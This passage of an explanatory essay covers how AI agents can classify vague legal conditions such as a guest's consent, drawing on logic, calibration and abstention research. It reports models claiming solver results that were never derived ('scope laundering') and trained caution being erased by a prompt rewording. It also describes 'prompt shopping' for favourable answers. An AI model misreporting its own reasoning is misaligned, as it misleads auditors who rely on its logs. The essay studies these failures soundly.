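People seem to agree more easily on which words will cause trouble than on how to apply them. In a 2024 experiment, 26 participants looked for open-textured terms in legal texts, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.7. On the simpler task of flagging clauses that contain such terms, four annotators did about as well as 24. A few hotel staff could therefore probably find the contestable conditions in their hotel's rules in an afternoon.

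### The same model asked in nine ways

A model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 hypothetical insurance disputes. In one dispute, based on a real American case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline. They worded each question in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the model agrees that the contractor is not covered.

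Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in 5 of 138 disputes and under eight of the nine in another 63. Some wordings contain a double negative that would also confuse people, but even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were fully consistent only a third of the time.

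Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond prediction and instruction-following because they were testing the claim that exposure to enormous amounts of text is enough. The set includes GPT-2, and its newest model is GPT-4, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models, which probably handle "not" much better. The finding about human judgment may last longer. With the prompt wording that worked best, GPT-4 matched the majority of human respondents in 83% of the disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint into the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage as an "escape of water", but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

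In practice, the wording of each question in a norm base is part of the norm's meaning. Two hotels that use the same rules and the same model, but phrase the consent question differently, may protect their guests differently. A party who can choose the wording can also keep rewording the question until the answer suits it, which critics of the legal use of models call "prompt shopping".

### One agent shares and the other punishes

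These differences become more serious when agents enforce norms against each other. Suppose the hotel lists its rooms on a booking platform, and both companies' agents use the same norm base, which includes the rule against sharing personal data without consent and two rules about enforcement. In the enforcement rules, *a* and *b* are members, and suspending a member means having no dealings with it for a week.

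Forbidden(*a*, send(*d*, *r*)) ∧ Sent(*a*, *d*, *r*) → Obliged(*b*, suspend(*a*))

Suspended(*b*, *a*) ∧ ¬Breach(*a*) → Obliged(*a*, suspend(*b*))

The first rule makes other members suspend a member that sends forbidden data. The second punishes a suspension without a breach, to discourage abuse.

The hotel's agent reads Anna's form, marks her agreement to unnamed "partners" as consent, and sends her number to the travel insurer. The platform's agent, which runs on a different model, reads the same form in an audit and marks consent as absent. Its engine derives that the hotel sent forbidden data, so the platform suspends the hotel. The hotel's engine still has consent marked as given, so it derives that there was no breach, that the suspension was wrongful, and that the hotel must suspend the platform in return. Every deduction is valid and neither company has changed a rule, but the two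 agents are in effect following different norms.

Suppose consent is similarly unclear in 40 of the hotel's messages each month, and the two models disagree as often as o3 and Gemini did. They will disagree about nine messages. In four or five of these, the hotel's agent sends the message and the platform's agent objects. In the rest, the hotel's agent holds back a message that the platform's agent would have allowed. Nobody is likely to complain about those, so a count of disputes will miss about half of the disagreements.

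Punishment may not reliably teach the hotel's agent how the platform interprets "consent". In an experiment reported in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent joined a group of agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". An agent that broke the norm received "No response." Agents that had only a memory of past rounds largely failed to learn the norms, even when they used a frontier model.

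Performance improved when the researchers added a component dedicated to working out the norm. But the better an agent followed the norm, the more it also copied the group's irrelevant habits, even when the researchers penalized the copying. The norms were arbitrary and the group gave no reasons, which made the task harder than it needs to be at the hotel. A hybrid system can attach the disputed mark, "consent: no", and the text of the form to the sanction. The hotel's agent could then determine what the disagreement was about, but not whether it had to defer.

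### Law as a shared classification

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, explain why a group that relies on its members for enforcement needs a single answer. In their model, a seller serves two buyers, who pay in advance, and the only penalty for a bad delivery is that buyers stay away for one period.

Suppose each buyer pays 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller values income in the next period at 90% of income now. Serving both buyers properly earns 45 from each in both periods, for a total of 90 + 0.9 × 90 = 171. If the seller cheats one buyer, it earns 145 in the current period. If only the cheated buyer stays away, the seller also earns 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 in the next period, and the total of 185.5 makes cheating worthwhile. If both buyers stay away, the seller is left with 145 and does better to deliver. In general, with price *P*, cost *c* and discount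 factor *δ*, only a joint boycott deters the seller when:

*δP* / (1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP* / (1 + 2*δ*)

Each buyer has private standards for what counts as a wrongful delivery, and others can't easily reproduce them. The buyers can boycott together only if they classify the same deliveries as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that supplies a "common logic", a public system of reasoning that gives each case one classification. A buyer may accept this system even if it sometimes departs from the buyer's own standards, as long as it agrees with them often enough to make joint enforcement worthwhile.

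Written rules are not enough to settle disagreements between reasonable classifiers. Hadfield and Weingast say the classifications need "a unique arbiter able to resolve complexities, ambiguities and gaps", which in their view helps explain why legal systems usually have a single highest court. Without such an arbiter, it is hard to tell whether a buyer who doesn't join a boycott judged the delivery acceptable or gave up on the whole arrangement. They conjecture that coordination can survive only a limited amount of this ambiguity.

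The norm base shared by the hotel and the platform therefore contains rules but lacks the arbiter that the theory also requires, so each company's model acts as its private standard. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly requires a platform to supply rules, including rules for how conflicts are adjudicated, before its agents count as a society.

The theory also allows a common logic that fails to protect guests. A common logic only has to serve the parties whose help is needed for enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast note that if a third buyer's help were unnecessary, their model would allow the other two to adopt a logic that ignored wrongs against that buyer. Anna doesn't enforce anything against the hotel or the platform, so an interpretation of "consent" that suits both companies could be stable and still leave her unprotected.

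### Can a classifier have authority?

If the group needs one answer, it could appoint a model to give it. Some judges have tried something close to this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that the US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Another judge, Joshua Deahl, used a model in an animal-cruelty case to test whether it is common knowledge that more than an hour in a car in 98-degree heat harms a dog. Supporters expect models to track ordinary readers more accurately than dictionaries do, limit judges' discretion, and make interpretation cheap.

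Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Better models might meet that objection, but not the one in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, which argues that applying a legal term always involves a judgment about what ought to count, and that crowdsourcing a term's meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. On this view, even a model that perfectly predicted what most people would say about Anna's form would have no right to decide her case. Some philosophers of law add that vague terms let the law respond to moral and social change, which a fixed classification would prevent.

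The objection is strong for public law. Courts and data protection authorities decide what consent means under the GDPR, and the hotel and the platform cannot transfer that power to a model by contract. The objection is much weaker for rules that the companies make for themselves. If they agree that a particular classifier will decide which restaurant bookings count as "late", the classifier has the authority to do so, because the parties bound by its decisions gave it that role.

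The objection rules out letting the model make the final decision, but even for consent, the hotel needs a provisional answer before any court has ruled. A model can supply that answer if the people affected can challenge it and the companies treat it as open to correction.

### Four ways to reach one answer

The simplest option is for every member to use *one common classifier*. This costs little. *SpecEval* estimates that judging one response cost between 0.03 and 0.7 cents at 2025 prices, depending on the model. A common classifier would also have prevented the feud over Anna's form, provided both agents gave it the same input and question.

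*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had each model rate each response ten times, with some randomness in the output. Even the most stable models gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. Yes-or-no marks may vary less than scores on a scale, but the members should still store each mark and reuse it. They should also keep using the same version of the model, since an unannounced update could change what the norm forbids.

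Shared error is the greater danger. If the common model wrongly classifies insurers as "partners", every agent makes the same mistake and no disagreement reveals it. The disagreement between the hotel and the platform at least showed that something needed attention.

*A panel vote* reduces dependence on one model. The three judges in *SpecEval* together cost about 1.2 cents per response. A vote always produces an answer, but that answer depends on the voting rule. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, Zhang and colleagues looked for cases in which all five models' responses broke the specification. They found this in 9.7% of the scenarios by majority vote, and in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to flag a response. The choice of voting rule affects the result more than most improvements to the models would.

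A majority can also depend on a single vote, as it did for about 42% of the responses in the larger comparison. Replacing one panel member could reverse many of those results. A panel gives little protection against errors its members share. Kohli's nine models were worth about two independent votes, and the judges in the CPR case were unanimous. When a condition is indeterminate, a vote only records which interpretation is more common among the models. The vote may be most useful for identifying split cases, so that the hotel knows which ones a person should review.

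*Human review* brings in someone who can telephone Anna, so it can supply missing facts as well as correct classification errors. A reviewer who spends one minute on a message costs about 24 cents at the average rate Ahmed and colleagues paid their raters ($14.33 an hour). That is twenty times the price of the three-model panel, and a privacy lawyer would cost far more.

People are less likely than copies of one model to repeat the same mistake everywhere, but they are also less consistent. If different employees handle the mail on Monday and Tuesday, two guests who signed the same form may get different treatment. A named employee can at least give reasons and answer for the decision. However, human review might not end the feud, because reviewers at the hotel and the platform could still disagree.

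*An appeal with binding rulings* comes closest to Hadfield and Weingast's arbiter. The common classifier gives a provisional mark, and a member who disputes it can take the case to a person or body that all members have accepted in advance. Nobody carries out a sanction until the ruling. To meet the theory's other requirements, the arbiter must have no interest in the outcome, publish its reasons, and let each side present facts that only that side knows. A model that also acts as a party's agent would be a poor arbiter, since *SpecEval* found that two of its three judges slightly favoured their own responses.

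Five one-hour appeal hearings a month would cost far more than the panel, which could vote on 1,000 messages a month for about $144 a year. But a ruling, for example that agreement to unnamed partners does not cover insurers, settles every later case with the same wording, and the members can add it to the norm base. Decisions should therefore become more consistent as rulings accumulate, though never completely consistent. The next form may mention "trusted partners", and a model will have to judge whether the earlier ruling applies. Models can disagree about this, as two did in the Dutch insolvency test when they drew opposite conclusions from one precedent.

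For indeterminate conditions, this combination seems the best of the four, because people review only the disputed cases and everyone gets the same answer afterwards. But it depends on somebody bringing the dispute. If the common classifier wrongly marks consent as given, neither company's agent will dispute it. Regular human checks of randomly chosen messages would catch some of these errors. A right of appeal for guests would too, but Anna can't use it unless someone tells her the insurer has her number.

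## Can doubt about a condition be carried through the logic?

An appeal depends on somebody noticing that a mark is open to dispute, and a plain yes or no doesn't show whether it is. Suppose a marketing firm asks the hotel for three guests' numbers. The first guest ticked "no". The second booked by telephone, so his file contains no form. Anna, the third, agreed to sharing with "partners who help us improve your stay". A cautious model marks consent as absent for all three, and the engine derives the same prohibition for each. That is right for the first guest, but the hotel could ask the second, and in Anna's case someone has to decide what "partners" means. The engine cannot treat the three differently because it receives the same mark for each.

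The model could instead pass its uncertainty about a condition to a logic that can work with it. Most of these logics are older than language models, and they differ in the kind of uncertainty they handle.

### Four kinds of mismatch

In *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh (2026) classify the ways a case can fail to match a norm. A condition is *contradicted* if it is false under every reasonable interpretation of the case description, *unmentioned* if no such interpretation makes it true or false, and *open-textured* if it is true under some and false under others. A thing, rather than a condition, is *specified* if the description is more specific about it than the norm requires.

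The example is a rule that drivers who turn left from a main road into a side road must signal at the junction. In the case, the driver of an agricultural tractor wanted to turn right from a road 7.6 metres wide, and signalled at a junction outside a built-up area. These facts contradict "wants to turn left" and don't mention a side road. "Main road" is open-textured, so it is unclear whether a 7.6-metre-wide road counts as one. The case also specifies that the vehicle is a tractor.

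The hotel's three guests illustrate the first three categories in order. Specified elements matter because courts sometimes make exceptions for them. If a hospital treating Anna after a fall asks for her number, the condition "third party" is true, but a judge would care much more that the third party is a hospital.

An unmentioned condition is a missing fact, and an open-textured one is a case of indeterminacy. Classification error has no category here because it is a fault in the model's answer, not a feature of the case. Some cases also fit none of the four categories. Suppose a guest writes "fine by me" under a paragraph about both the newsletter and data sharing. If he meant both, the condition that he consented to data sharing is true. If he meant only the newsletter, the condition is undecided, because the file contains nothing else about his consent to sharing.

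The researchers tested four models on six German traffic cases containing 18 mismatches, only four of which were open-textured conditions. No legal expert had checked the labels. GPT-4.1 found three of the four and raised three false alarms, while Gemini 3.0 Pro found two and raised none. The test shows that models can sometimes recognize open texture, but not how reliably.

### What contracts leave unsaid

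Much of what people infer from a document depends on unstated assumptions. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this using a collection of real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement, which is labeled as entailed by the passage, contradicted by it, or neutral.

The researchers relabelled 400 examples under strict logic, counting a statement as entailed only if the passage could not be true while the statement was false. 71 examples moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while only 18 moved out of neutral. In one example, the passage lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement says that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The statement follows from the passage only if the agreement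 states the purpose of the disclosure.

Other decisions look pedantic. One clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", but the new label leaves open whether this includes spoken information. Most lawyers would probably say that speaking is a way of disclosing something. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mainly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

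Five models then translated the examples into logic, and a solver called Z3 classified them. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 had wrongly classified a neutral statement as entailed in 12.1% of examples. With the solver, this fell to 1.1%, but the opposite error, classifying an entailed statement as neutral, rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. Both shifts occurred with all five models. A solver can use only the assumptions in its input, so it returns "neutral" whenever the translation leaves out a necessary one. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, partly because 23.6% of its translations never became usable programs.

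The researchers also had each model classify the translated examples as if it had run the solver. Models often reported an entailment or a contradiction where the real solver returned "neutral", which the researchers call "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if invalid inputs are excluded. All five models were more accurate overall than the solver, so their unstated assumptions were often useful. But an auditor who reads "derived by formal reasoning" in the hotel's log needs to know that a derivation took place, so the log entry should come from the engine and not from the model's account of it.

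Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer. A lawyer would then rule only on those assumptions. For Anna's form, the lawyer might have to decide only whether a travel insurer is a partner who helps to improve a stay.

### A third truth value

Three-valued logic can also show which doubts are worth resolving. The logician Stephen Kleene's 1938 version adds the value "unknown" to "true" and "false". The negation of an unknown statement is unknown. A statement whose parts are joined by "and" is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and unknown otherwise.

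The table applies this to the data-sharing rule when consent is unknown.

| Personal data | Third party | Consent | Does the rule forbid sending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| No | No | Unknown | No |

Doubt about consent matters only when the other two conditions hold. Suppose consent is doubtful for 200 of the hotel's messages in a month, but only 30 of those would send personal data to a third party. The hotel then needs to resolve the doubt for only those 30.

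When two conditions are unknown, checking the easier one first can save work. Suppose the agent knows neither whether the recipient is a third party nor whether the guest consented. It should first compare the recipient's address with the one on the booking, which takes almost no effort. If the recipient is the guest, nobody has to ask about consent.

The norm base must also keep "unknown" separate from "not forbidden". If it permits whatever the engine cannot prove to be forbidden, a message goes out even when consent is unknown. To prevent this, it should permit sending only when the prohibition is false, not merely unproved.

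Kleene's logic sometimes loses conclusions that are certain. Suppose the hotel adds two rules about requests from outside firms. The agent must reply with the number if the guest has consented, and with a refusal if the guest has not. When consent is unknown, each duty is unknown, so the logic returns "unknown" for whether the agent has to reply, even though the agent has to reply in either case.

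### Every admissible reading

Supervaluation recovers that conclusion. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the method in 1966, and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. It applies ordinary two-valued logic to every admissible way of making a vague term precise. A conclusion counts as established only if it holds in every case.

"Partners who help us improve your stay" might have three admissible readings. The narrow one covers only firms that serve guests inside the hotel. A middle reading adds firms that sell services for the trip, and a broad one covers any business under contract with the hotel.

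| Recipient | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Does the rule forbid sending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spa in the hotel | Consent | Consent | Consent | No |
| Travel insurer with a hotel contract | No consent | Consent | Consent | Indeterminate |
| Political campaign | No consent | No consent | No consent | Yes |

The agent can therefore answer the spa and the campaign without anyone deciding what "partners" means. The duty to reply holds on every reading, so the agent must also give the insurer some kind of answer.

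Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' definition of "open-textured" has nearly the same structure, though they do not mention supervaluation. One difference is that their interpretations can leave a condition undecided, whereas in supervaluation the condition must be either true or false on each reading.

The calculation takes little compute. With five vague terms and three readings of each, the model has to answer 15 questions, and the engine runs once for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Each term has to keep the same reading throughout a run, because otherwise one rule could treat the insurer as a partner while another did not.

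Choosing the readings is harder, because "admissible" is itself vague. If the hotel's lawyers list every reading that anyone might defend, almost every case becomes indeterminate, but listing only one decides the question in advance. Supervaluation also doesn't protect against classification errors. If the model mistakes the insurer for the hotel's spa, every reading gives the same wrong answer.

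### A 70% chance of consent

Neither method distinguishes a slight doubt from a serious one. Probabilistic logic does, by representing doubt as a number. ProbLog, an extension of Prolog, attaches a probability to each uncertain fact. A "possible world" is one complete assignment of true and false to those facts. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a world. The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds in which it follows.

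Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.98 that the message contains personal data, 0.99 that the recipient is a third party, and 0.70 that the guest consented. The prohibition follows in only one of the eight worlds:

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.291

If several rules lead to the same conclusion, their probabilities do not simply add up. Suppose the hotel also forbids sending the data of guests under 16 to third parties, and there is a 5% chance that the guest is under 16. Adding the probabilities of the two rules gives about 0.340, but this counts the worlds in which both apply twice. The correct probability is:

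0.98 × 0.99 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.325

Each additional fact doubles the number of worlds, so ProbLog compiles the possible proofs into a compact formula instead of listing every world.

In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies some of the probabilities. The probability of the conclusion changes smoothly with the network's output, so the network can be trained on known conclusions. In the standard demonstration, it learns to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. But training on conclusions alone can produce reasoning shortcuts, as in the driving system that represents pedestrians as red lights.

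The main weakness of a single probability is that it doesn't distinguish error from indeterminacy. Suppose one guest's form is a smudged scan, and the model gives a probability of 0.70 that the tick is beside "yes". A better scan would settle the question. For Anna's form, the model also gives 0.70, but because about 70 in 100 lawyers would say that her agreement covers the insurer, and no further fact about the form would settle that. ProbLog calculates the same 0.291 in both cases.

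The two kinds of doubt also create different risks. If ten guests have smudged forms and the agent shares all ten numbers, about three of the disclosures will probably be violations. If ten guests signed Anna's form, a single court ruling on its wording could make either all ten disclosures violations or none. The average may be three in both situations, but the second is much riskier for the hotel. The hotel should therefore store the kind of doubt with the probability.

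### Sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers. For a yes-or-no condition, the set can be "yes", "no" or both, and "both" is a natural signal to abstain. Waldner and colleagues suggested conformal prediction for choosing their robot's safety margin.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The hotel collects *n* messages with known answers and records the model's score for each correct answer. It then chooses an acceptable error rate *α*. The threshold *τ* is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. For a new message, the set contains every answer with a score of at least *τ*.

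With 199 messages and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 0.05 × 200 = 10. Suppose the tenth smallest score is 0.30. If the model gives a new message 0.85 for "yes" and 0.15 for "no", the set contains only "yes". If it gives 0.60 and 0.40, the set contains both answers, and the agent has to ask someone.

The guarantee is that the set *C*(*X*) contains the correct answer *Y* with a probability of at least 1 − *α*:

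P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

This holds for any classifier, since a poor one returns both answers more often. But it assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the old and new messages could have arrived in any order. The assumption fails if the hotel redesigns its form, or if a marketing firm keeps rewording its requests to get a "yes".

The guarantee is also an average over all messages. Suppose the system returns both answers for 800 out of 1,000 messages. Those responses always include the correct answer, so all 50 errors that a 95% target permits could fall among the other 200. The system would then meet its target even though a quarter of its definite answers were wrong.

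Indeterminate cases cause a deeper problem, because the procedure needs correct answers to calibrate against. Researchers often use the majority vote of several experts instead. Stutz and colleagues tested this on classifying skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree. Sets calibrated on majority votes for 72% coverage fell short of that target by 10% on average when measured against the experts' full range of opinions.

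Their solution is to draw several labels for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' opinions. If 70 of 100 lawyers would say "yes" about Anna's form and the rest "no", about 30% of the sampled labels are "no". The guarantee then covers the labels that experts would give. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) argues that this is the best anyone can do when labels come from annotators. A well-calibrated system might well return both answers for Anna's form, which is useful information about lawyers' opinions but doesn't guarantee anything about whether she consented.

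### When the agent should ask

How much doubt the agent should tolerate depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that asking a guest costs one unit of trouble, and that sharing her number without consent costs 20. If *p* is the probability that she consented, the expected cost of sharing without asking is 20(1 − *p*). This is cheaper than asking only if:

20(1 − *p*) < 1, so *p* > 0.95

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for exam questions. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). In the hotel's case, compared with asking, sharing correctly is one unit better and sharing wrongly is 19 units worse. So *L* is 19, and the threshold is again 19/20, or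 0.95.

The agent can also refuse without asking. If a needless refusal is a loss of two units, the expected loss from refusing is 2*p*, which is lower than the loss from asking when *p* is below 0.5. The agent should therefore refuse below 0.5, share above 0.95 and ask in between.

These thresholds assume that the message certainly contains personal data and that the recipient is certainly a third party. Otherwise the agent should use the probability that the whole rule forbids sending. Suppose the recipient is a third party, the probability of consent is 94%, and the probability that the data are personal is 50%. A threshold on consent alone would make the agent ask. But the probability of a violation is 50% × 6% = 3%, which is below the 5% limit, so the agent can send the message.

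The rule also assumes that asking someone resolves the doubt. A colleague who interprets Anna's form can only offer another opinion, but Anna can give new consent that names the insurer, and then nobody has to decide what "partners" meant.

### Can the agent rely on a model's confidence?

The 0.95 threshold works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it assigns 95% probability to are right.

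Language models' raw confidence scores are poorly calibrated for judgments about harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on judging about 1,400 items from seven safety test sets. All six were overconfident. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 12.6 to 36.8 percentage points.

A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced this gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It converts a probability *p* into log-odds, divides them by a fitted number *T*, and converts the result back:

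*p*′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*T*))

The fitted *T* ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1. A raw confidence of 99.9% would become about 93% at *T* = 2.7 and 68% at *T* = 9.0. Neither is high enough for the hotel's agent to share a number without asking.

The correction keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot help a model that is equally confident about its right and wrong answers. Hu also measured what happens when human reviewers take the half of each model's answers that it is least confident about. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but was still 24.7% for OLMo 2. Only Qwen2.5-32B got below the hotel's 5% limit, and it had to refer half its cases to do so.

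Classifiers built for safety were better calibrated on average in the same study. However, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate safety classifiers in its tests, had less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard was also more prone to errors with over 90% confidence, which would pass the hotel's threshold.

Overconfidence is likely to be worst in difficult cases. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), commercial models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction fitted to all of the hotel's mail could therefore look well calibrated overall and still leave the model overconfident about unclear consent forms.

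Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decide when to abstain on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored worse than the zero they would have earned by never answering. Their scores improved at every penalty when each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent.

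*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even less response to the stakes. The ten models tested barely abstained more often as penalties rose to as much as 100 points. On a very hard exam, all ten scored better when an external rule applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. GPT-5 nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004 at high penalties, but no model's average reached zero.

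Confidence is still connected with behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that both stated confidence and confidence calculated from a model's output probabilities help to predict when it will abstain. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which measured confidence before offering models the chance to withdraw their answers, found that reported confidence tracks whether a model will stand by its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

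The wording of the instructions can affect abstention more than the stated threshold does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The 91% figure alone could therefore be mistaken for caution about the stakes.

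Training did not reliably fix this. One model that had learned to abstain answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. If a hotel's agent had learned caution in this way, editing the prompt to make replies shorter could remove that caution.

Applying the threshold in ordinary code outside the model is safer, after correcting the confidence scores on labelled examples. In Moon's test, this system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and was right on 71% of those. At 0.9 it answered only 4% and was right on 89%. The correction did not always transfer to new material. After correction on one set of trivia questions, the system scored worse on another set, at a threshold of 0.75, than it would have by always abstaining.

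These models are much smaller than the best current ones, and they were tested on trivia questions rather than consent forms. The hotel would need to calibrate on its own mail anyway. If it checks 59 randomly chosen marks that cleared the 0.95 threshold and finds them all correct, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among such marks is below 5%. If one is wrong, it would need about 93 checks in total for the same confidence.

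The checkers have to find out whether each guest still consents, not just reread the form. If 6% of the guests who ticked "yes" have since withdrawn by telephone and nobody updated their files, a ticked form alone cannot justify 0.95, so the agent should ask every time. For Anna's agreement to unnamed partners, even a telephone call cannot establish the correct mark, so the agent should ask her for a new answer that names the insurer, whatever the model's number.

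## Can norms be rewritten so that their conditions are easier to classify?

When the agent asks Anna for a new answer that names the travel insurer, her consent becomes easier to judge without improving the model. The hotel could also make its rules' conditions easier to judge by rewording the rules, telling the model how to interpret them, supplying past decisions, or replacing a vague condition with something a database records. All of these have drawbacks, and the last can change what the rule forbids.

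### Finding the doubtful words

Vague terms are easiest to fix before anyone has encoded the rule. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to find open-textured terms, because these lead to inconsistent interpretation and hinder automatic processing. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws and sorted them into vague terminology, delegation to the executive, circular references and contradictory clauses. Vague terminology, such as "appropriate measures", was the most common type. However, the count comes from a single model, and some phrases that look vague may never cause a dispute.

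Testing a rule on cases is more informative than asking whether its wording is vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each rater whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. "Permits" counts as 1, "prohibits" as 0, and "neither" as 0.5. If *x̄* is the average over all raters, the ambiguity score for that case is:

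4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average is 0.5.

An average of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Suppose the hotel asks ten employees whether its rule permits sending Anna's number to the insurer. If five say the rule permits it and five say the rule prohibits it, the hotel has to choose between two interpretations. If all ten say the rule does neither, the hotel needs a new clause. The total score is 1 in both cases, but it splits exactly into a part for indecision within individual employees and a part for disagreement between them, so the hotel can tell which problem it has.

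In the main test, 30 people judged each of 20 university speech policies on 20 real campus controversies. Language models playing different stakeholders ranked the policies by ambiguity, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human one. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much less well. Dong and colleagues also designed a set of policies whose apparent clarity was misleading, and direct ratings put these in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The correlation in the main test was moderate and covered only one subject area, so a hotel could use simulated raters to pick out suspicious clauses, but it should then ask real people about them.

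Someone encoding a norm doesn't have to settle the meaning of a vague term immediately. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic programming tool that gives such a term a range of possible values. For example, the difference between robbery and snatch theft can depend on how closely an object adhered to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The tool derives a separate result for each level of adherence. If a photograph later shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, the user adds a constraint that excludes the levels inconsistent with the photograph. The hotel could likewise keep its three readings of "partners" until a ruling eliminates some of them.

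### Three judges against two

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make a written rule more consistent, revising its text and telling the judging models how to read it. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

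The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who give the answer *y*, and the sum runs over "yes" and "no". Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they divide evenly. If three of five judges say "yes" and two say "no", it is:

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.971

A four-to-one split gives 0.722, so a single dissenter produces about three-quarters of the highest score five judges can reach.

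For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The most divisive rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. These figures imply a three-to-two split in roughly half of all conversations.

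Much of this disagreement is probably about relevance. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality, and it is unclear whether a pancake recipe breaks this rule by not mentioning equality. The hotel's data-sharing rule avoids this question because it has explicit conditions, which a message without personal data does not meet. The hotel should therefore expect less disagreement than these figures suggest.

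### Twelve ways to read a rule

He and colleagues had the same models judge 5,000 conversations again under the five most divisive rules, this time with an instruction on how to interpret the rule. They adapted 12 such instructions from a handbook of legal interpretation. Under "Narrow", the judge is told to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and under "Broad", to serve the rule's purpose. Other instructions tell the judge to treat any list as complete ("negative implication"), to assume that every word adds something ("surplus meaning"), or to read the parts of a rule as compatible ("harmonization").

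The table shows the average entropy with no instruction, with the instruction that worked best for that rule, and with the one that worked worst.

| The response must … | No instruction | Best of 12 | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
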